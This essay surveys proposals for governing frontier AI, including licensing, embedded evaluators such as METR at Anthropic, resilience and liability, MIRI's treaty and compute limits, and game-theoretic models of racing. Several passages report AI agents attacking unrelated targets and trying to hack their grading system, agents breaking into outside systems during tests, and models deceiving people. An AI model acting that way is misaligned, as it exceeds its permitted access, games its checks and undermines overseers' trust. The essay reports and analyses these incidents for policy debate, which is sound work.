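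Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it stopped complying, and a private body that ignored violations could lose its authorisation.

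Protecting certified developers from lawsuits gives them a reason to accept scrutiny without anyone having to write a detailed code, but a company that expects to win in court has little to gain from joining. Victims of misuse give up a claim against the developer in exchange for standards they had no part in choosing. The bargain is fair to them only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for the lost claims.

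### Evaluators inside the company

All these schemes would have someone inspect a developer from time to time, often just before it releases a model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a non-government organisation that tests models for deception, explains why this may be too late. Companies use new models internally long before they release them, and a model that has escaped its developer's control could do damage during that time, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and an examiner who sees only the finished model learns little about these procedures or about what the model did before release.

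Apollo Research's main example is an attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them. He concludes that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had been its own.

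That essay makes embedded evaluators the first step towards pacing frontier AI development. The evaluators would check that a developer keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. They would also examine the developer's models and how it trains them, and help judge whether the models behave as intended. Without evaluators, a company's promise to slow down would be hard to verify, because rivals cannot see whether it is training a model in secret. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step and called on governments to require it of other developers.

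The proposals put different people in charge of checking, and the penalties for failure vary even more:

| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Is it compulsory? | What a developer risks by failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | A public authority, with outside experts | Yes | Permission to release a model, or perhaps to train it |
| Aircraft-style testing | Technical testers and auditors | Yes | A government order that blocks or reverses the release |
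| Regulatory markets | A licensed private regulator that the developer chooses | Yes | The approval of a regulator that the law obliges it to have |
| Private governance | An authorised private body | No | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Embedded evaluators | An outside team working inside the company | Not under Anthropic's commitment | Its reputation |

Anthropic began the arrangement in October 2026. It gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). It is also working with the consultancy Accenture and another outside evaluator, SecureBio (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). The company presents this as a way to be accountable for information that it cannot publish because criminals or competitors could use it. The public would have to trust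 the evaluators' account of what they saw.

### The dispute over METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would require many of METR's staff to withdraw, since auditors should not have lived with or dated the people they audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, a minority of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

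METR accepts no cash from developers for its services, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Its other funding raises a subtler problem because it has links to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, paid for the organisation from which METR grew, and for a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always intended the RAND money for METR but admits to having no proof.

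Gyges considers METR's lack of authority the least serious of these objections, but it may be the hardest to answer. METR's staff know that Anthropic can end their access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot expel a government supervisor.

Some of the financial objections have partial remedies. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, which could pay for a much larger staff, but more money does not settle whether its donors have interests in the companies it examines. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would cost little and would test the accusation directly. Public supervisors have stronger protection. The agency that supervises national banks in the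 United States gets its money from fees that the banks must pay whatever it finds. A similar levy on AI developers would also address Karpf's worry about who pays the evaluators.

Access is useful only if evaluators can decide what to look for. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific claims about safety, which the evaluators then try to verify or refute in public. For instance, a company might claim that its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and an evaluator could look for a use that they miss. Apollo Research has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations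 foundations* similarly recommends that reports state what claim a test was meant to examine and give the evidence that its result is valid.

Evaluators also need some privacy from the company. If a developer can see the test questions, it can train its next model to pass them without making it any safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust the independence or the results of evaluators who lack such protection. In a 2026 pilot, the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's model Gemini with prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept its own secrets from the testers (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The pilot used special hardware to confirm which code was running, but some things could not be verified, and the testers still had to trust Google at certain points in the process.

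The rules on publication have changed most. In its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Claude, METR signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It later said that these were informal pilots and should not be called audits (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). Anthropic could still veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. For the embedded team, Anthropic gave up the veto and said that it would demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as Dmytro Sizov reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

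The first large test of openness came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not only the categories it had announced. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator wholly under Anthropic's control would be very unlikely to have published that. But readers who want to judge which of the two is right cannot examine much of the evidence.

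Outside evaluation is less settled in AI than in accounting. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could check. An evaluator's favourable verdict is therefore partly a personal judgement. Cotra wants developers to publish the evidence itself, so that many researchers can dispute it and standards can develop from the debate. Some of that evidence would be valuable to competitors, so companies are unlikely to volunteer all of it.

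*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* criticizes the whole approach, arguing that evaluators give companies good publicity while waiting for a chance to stop a dangerous release. A reader replied that this waiting is useful because laws need people who can enforce them. A legislature will find it easier to act if trained evaluators with working methods already exist, since it would only have to make their access compulsory. This would answer the complaint that Anthropic can end METR's access. But to resemble the bank supervisors Amodei cites, evaluators would also need the backing of an agency that could punish a company for what they found.

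## The case for resilience and ordinary law

Safety frameworks, licences and embedded evaluators all depend on someone recognising a dangerous model in time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that anyone inside or outside the companies can foresee AI's harms well enough to justify special control over it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. They would leave most control with the people and organisations that use AI, under ordinary law and the regulators who already oversee medicine, aviation and other industries. They would also invest heavily in defences against misuse.

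Narayanan and Kapoor object in particular to basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Car insurers can work out probabilities from records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate them from the rules of the game. An AI catastrophe has no set of similar past events and no precise model to calculate from, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by factors of ten or more. Nobody can reliably estimate the drawbacks of a restriction either, or be sure that it would reduce the risk. They add that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that standard, requiring a licence to train a model needs a much stronger justification than funding better defences.

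Their position also depends on a forecast that AI will change society slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Its example is a 2021 essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what AI would be like in 2026. He was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society.

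### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because they distinguish AI methods from applications and adoption. A method is a technique that makes AI more capable, such as the large language model. An application is a product that someone builds with a method, and adoption happens when people change how they work to use the product. Methods can improve very quickly, but there are separate limits on how fast people can build applications and adopt them.

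AI applications take time because developers have to make them reliable, and tests can mislead. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases. Developers also have to learn slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trial and improvement.

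Adoption is slow because organisations have to change. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity had not visibly raised productivity. Factories benefited only after their owners had rearranged them around production lines and trained workers differently. Generative AI seemed to spread faster, with 40% of American adults using it by August 2024, but most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

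Later observers have found this part of the argument persuasive. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), finds that people are adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. The journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had asked whether AI is normal, agreed that its effects on jobs had so far been slow. Because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, a technical breakthrough would not count against their argument, but rapid adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences would.

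Criminals, however, can skip most of this process. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system safely, but an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), so on misuse they argue instead that defenders can keep up with attackers if society prepares.

### Resilience in practice

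The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, whose work the 2025 essay draws on, describe four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution are meant to prevent harm, which requires knowing what the harm will be. Liability makes someone pay afterwards. Resilience is a system's capacity to deal with harm, which people build beforehand so that a shock does less damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience because most resilience policies are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Anton Leicht makes a related case in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024). If progress stalled, politicians might lose interest while computing power kept getting cheaper, and the next advance could then come very fast. A government with skilled staff and good information would be better prepared for both than one with rules that assume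 steady progress.

In cybersecurity, resilience mostly means finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was to patch software faster, improve operating systems and pay people who reported flaws. Free automated tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human can match, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses find and fix flaws, which they often cannot afford to do themselves. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like, then flag and contain anything unusual.

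Defences close to the point of attack can also work when harmful requests to a model look the same as harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can spot a suspicious message whoever wrote it. A terrorist with AI-generated instructions for a virus would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers request and refuse dangerous ones, whether the customer got the instructions from a model, a textbook or a colleague.

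Incident reporting spreads knowledge of failures. If hospitals had to report when an AI tool harmed a patient, other hospitals could check for the same fault. Narayanan and Kapoor also want legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, because companies may prefer to hide failures.

Liability gives companies a reason to look for problems that no regulator has thought of, because a developer that must pay for the damage its AI agents cause will spend money on preventing it. Liability works best when a victim can show what caused the harm, which is fairly easy after a car crash but very hard when the complaint is that a social media feed harmed teenagers. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company's owners too little reason to be careful when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. If a firm worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, its owners bear at most 5% of the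 cost.

Having many competing suppliers limits how far one fault can spread. In the 2000s, worms that attacked Microsoft Windows did great damage because so many computers ran it. If thousands of applications depended on one AI model, a flaw in that model would make all of them vulnerable.

This programme requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to change their habits. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on this underwhelming, and they think its slowness is one reason sudden executive action against a few AI companies looks attractive.

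### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggests in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that defenders might get enough time from the delay before a new AI ability becomes widely available. She observes that the first model with a given ability is expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls steeply. Within a couple of years, an ability that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful home computer. Toner compares permanent restrictions to controlling uranium in a world where bombs needed less and less of it. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

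Toner would instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the interval between an ability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Anthropic tried to use such an interval when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview.

If people see the ability coming, they can start preparing before it appears. Suppose that tests give three months' warning and that freely available models catch up nine months after the ability appears, so defenders have 12 months. If hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable systems, they will be exposed for six months. Developers could close that gap by delaying the release of open models for six months, or evaluators could do so by spotting the ability six months sooner, and Toner supports both approaches.

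The approach needs less foresight than a rule based on the abilities of models that don't yet exist, but it still requires estimating which dangerous ability is coming, how soon cheap models will have it, and how long the defences will take. Evaluators can identify the ability partly by testing the frontier model, but they may miss it. A new technique could also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In either case, defenders might have almost no time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that openly available models were only months behind the best closed ones, which is very little time to rebuild a power grid's security.

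Toner accepts that attackers could still do enormous damage if several threats arrived at once. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because societies have adapted to dangerous tools before but have no experience controlling machines more capable than themselves.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Ordinary law improves through experience. After an accident, investigators find the cause, courts award damages and engineers change the design. This works well when accidents are small, frequent and reversible, but it may fail if society cannot recover from the first serious accident.

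Two invented hazards show the difference. The first causes 1,000 accidents in its first year, each costing $1 million, and the annual loss halves every year as people learn. The second has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a single irreversible disaster that costs $1 trillion, and people learn nothing about preventing it from years without a disaster. For each hazard, a restriction that prevents all the harm costs $600 million a year.

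| | Frequent small accidents | One irreversible disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss in the first year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss over ten years under ordinary law | about $2 billion | about $10 billion |
| Cost of the restriction over ten years | $6 billion | $6 billion |

Although the hazards look identical in the first year, ordinary law costs less than the restriction for the accidents but more for the disaster. This comparison probably understates the difference, because nobody could compensate the victims of a disaster that destroyed the courts, and some people would refuse to put a price on human extinction.

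This objection weakens the case for liability more than the case for resilience, because measures such as DNA screening work before an attack. If defences cost $1 billion over the decade and cut the chance of disaster by 60%, the total expected cost would be about $5 billion, which is less than the restriction's. Whether such defences exist depends on the danger. Screening can block known routes to a biological weapon, but it is much less clear what would protect society from an AI system that nobody could control.

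The result also depends on the 0.1% figure, the kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. At 0.01% a year, the expected loss from the disaster would be only $1 billion over the decade, and at 1% it would be nearly $100 billion. This uncertainty does not favour inaction, because someone who considered those two probabilities equally likely would expect a loss of about $48 billion, far more than the restriction costs. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the equal weights are also guesses.

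"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk, because its true probability may be zero and research could settle whether it is. The paper compares this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. But the astronomers had seven years to measure, whereas AI researchers might have to assess the risk of misalignment while developers are already building the systems that could pose it.

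### The danger of concentrated control

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that restrictions can themselves lead to catastrophe. If safety depends on a few companies or officials controlling powerful models, one theft of model weights or one cheaper training method could end that control, and society would have neglected its other defences. Those in control could also abuse their power. In the invented example, the restriction is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year to the chance of an equally harmful disaster, a probability too small for anyone to measure.

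Supporters of resilience also expect restrictions to grow. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to control open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Officials and courts later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Nuclear controls have lasted longer partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and AI has no equivalent.

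The reply is a good reason to count the risks on both sides, but wide distribution can be irreversible too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2025 essay that releasing open models, which they favour as a way to promote competition, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course would not affect copies already in circulation.

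### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs, but he thought that dangers unknown even to AI developers justified extraordinary government powers. In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that AI might again give attackers the advantage and that limiting access to the most advanced systems could help briefly, but they thought this time would be wasted unless governments used it to strengthen defences. Two months later, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that their framework would hold "unless and until" there was some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

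Kapoor and Narayanan made larger concessions in September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admitted that, because AI's abilities are uneven, they had underestimated how quickly it could become good at hacking.

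The admission about development matters most for who should govern AI. A year earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan's guide had placed AI's risks at the point of deployment, where customers, courts and industry regulators can intervene, but none of these groups can monitor a model that is still in its developer's lab. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how the companies govern themselves, which brings them closer to supporters of public regulation.

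Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer defences against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They would also rather spend extra money on controlling AI agents, by monitoring them and limiting what they can access, than on giving them the right goals. The September essay argues that AI's dangers develop gradually enough for people to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. But people would catch clumsy agents first in any case, so these incidents are weak evidence that they would also catch a more capable agent in time.

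## The case for a halt or a collective decision on the pace

Resilience works only if a dangerous AI system leaves people time to respond. Supporters of a halt think that the first system able to overpower humanity might leave them none, and that nobody can tell in advance which system that will be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, has produced the most detailed plans for stopping. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would go extinct if anyone used anything like present methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its writers call an illustration because they are not experts in international law.

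### Stopping before an unknown threshold

The argument for MIRI's fuller proposal requires less certainty about extinction than the book's title suggests. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that nobody would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. They add that researchers can't reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set a cautious limit and stay below it. Otherwise, they might discover where the danger begins only after a model has reached it.

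This argument is weaker the more warning one expects. Suppose that one of the next ten frontier models will be the first that humans cannot control, and that each is equally likely to be that model. Building three more then carries a 30% risk. If tests would reveal the danger in time four times out of five, the risk falls to 6%. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI's dangers to develop gradually, would put more faith in such warnings than MIRI does. Even so, a 6% risk of extinction is very high, so someone who accepts the rest of the example needs almost perfect tests to justify continuing to build.

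Scher and colleagues also think a later halt would be harder to enforce. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and there would be more chips to find. They doubt that better defences could make up for this, because attackers may have a lasting advantage with some technologies, such as biological weapons, and a temporary one with others.

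However, uncertainty about the threshold doesn't determine where to stop. Someone who knew nothing about its position couldn't rule out that current models had passed it. MIRI proposes setting the limit below what developers have already done.

### What the MIRI treaty would prohibit

The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit.

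A fixed limit on training compute would not restrain AI abilities for long, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would once have needed 27 times as much compute. A single invention can also bring a sudden gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by an estimated factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

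For this reason the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop capabilities from rising. They expect the ban to affect thousands or tens of thousands of specialists. They would still allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The halt might last decades, until researchers had years of success in solving problems of alignment, or making AI systems reliably act as people intend.

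The prohibition would have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, damage to industry and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that the risk of abuse is worse on the present course, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people.

### A public statement and a bill

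Other campaigners have asked for a ban without specifying how it would work. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, released a short Statement on Superintelligence that attracted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, the former White House strategist Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They wanted a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In an accompanying poll, about 64% of respondents agreed that nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable (Futurism's *Steves Unite*).

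The condition about public support means that a developer would need the public's consent even if every scientist considered its superintelligence safe. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before deploying it. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty".

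Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower threshold than MIRI's that might include models already on sale. They would also ban AI with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Models have already deceived people in tests. By choosing early warning signs, Sanders and Casar avoid having to predict which model will be dangerous, but they leave officials to decide how much deception counts.

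When the bill appeared, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Some critics told Casar that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of American policy but would not delay the domestic pause until one was reached.

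### Pacing without a halt

Amodei had proposed something milder eleven days earlier. In that essay, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
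2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

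Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, and studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believed that even one or two extra years to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

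Two of Dario Amodei's rivals backed his call to slow down within hours. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks, and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access (Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). They were under pressure from their own industry. Days before, an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused the company's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Neither man specified a pace in these replies or said what a company would have to give up.

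In November, Amodei still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued for continuing on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. In December he said that he would support a verifiable global pause that included China (Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). His disagreement with MIRI is now somewhat less about whether a halt is desirable and more about whether anyone can arrange one.

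They also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei has suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates, with great uncertainty, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If that is even roughly right, the rule would provide only a small part of the one or two years Amodei hopes for.

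### The race as a stag hunt

Agreement among chief executives did not end the race. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) explains why with a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters would rather have the stag, so one leaves only for fear that another will. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

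Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, see two such games, one between companies and one between governments. American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying the rules would let China win, so ending the international race would remove the main excuse for the domestic one.

A simple version has two players, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

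| | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players pace or both race, neither gains by switching alone. A's best choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability that B will pace. Pacing gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* is above two thirds. A player who thinks the other side is 60% likely to pace will still race.

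The result changes if racing alone becomes more attractive. With a prize of *T* in place of 3, and *T* below 4, pacing pays only when *p* is above 2/(6 − *T*):

| Prize for racing alone | Trust needed for pacing to pay |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | above 67% |
| 3.5 | above 80% |
| 3.9 | above 95% |
| 5 | pacing never pays |

Once the prize for racing alone exceeds 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would get more if both paced. Reassurance can't solve this, but a penalty for racing alone can. For example, if racing alone is worth 5, a penalty of 2 restores the original stag hunt.

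Landemore and Tang argue that assurance can end the race without coercion. That is true only if the prize for winning is small enough, and any belief about its size is a forecast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. A government that believes this, and expects to control the result, may consider a short lead worth almost any risk. Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so he seems to hold a view of this kind.

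Forecasts of danger have the opposite effect. If both players decide that racing together is worth 1 instead of 2, the trust needed in the original game falls from two thirds to one half. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that the prize is as large as Amodei assumes, and asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, Bauschard sees little reason to assume that the leading country would still control it.

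Some public statements fit the stag hunt. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would also pause, and Amodei said something similar (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). But these statements are weak evidence, because even a player who planned to break the agreement and race would want to sound cooperative. That player gets 3 if the other side paces and 2 if it doesn't.

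### China, inspections and force

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not. Scher and colleagues accept that an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Even a joint American and Chinese pause would need global enforcement, since developers elsewhere could probably catch up in a couple of years. Lifland would still have the United States pause its AI research first, to show that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The longer the talks took, the more of its lead the United States would lose, and Lifland's plan relies on that lead if the talks fail.

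Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping China behind. His September essay also asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chinese government dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Export controls make it harder for China to race, but they also make an American promise of restraint less credible. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes moving verification to a process under the United Nations General Assembly, which would give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a say.

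Any agreement would need inspections that work even when governments distrust each other. MIRI would focus them on hardware because most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. MIRI's proposed treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and intelligence agencies would look for existing ones through purchase records, power use and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret facilities probably did not exist yet. They concede that monitoring data centres would no longer be enough if training came to need far fewer chips.

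MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty governed by an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would approve inspections at short notice, but its decisions would have to be unanimous, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own facilities. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which both are expected to use under the treaty, or withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

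Members could use sanctions and visa bans against other violators and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks. Such attacks could start a war, but MIRI argues that a state afraid of superintelligence might attack even without a treaty, and that a treaty would give it other things to try first. This argument is more convincing when the violator is a small country with a secret data centre than when it is a nuclear power, which could retaliate.

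MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests they start with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then add secure communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which resembles one of these early measures but doesn't restrict training by either country.

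### A citizens' assembly

Inspectors can report how fast a developer is moving, but someone has to decide how fast is acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, but Landemore and Tang object that these evaluators would work for the companies and judge them by thresholds the companies chose. A rival company would have little reason to trust the result, and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang would add a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and national governments, so that it could serve as a witness every side believes.

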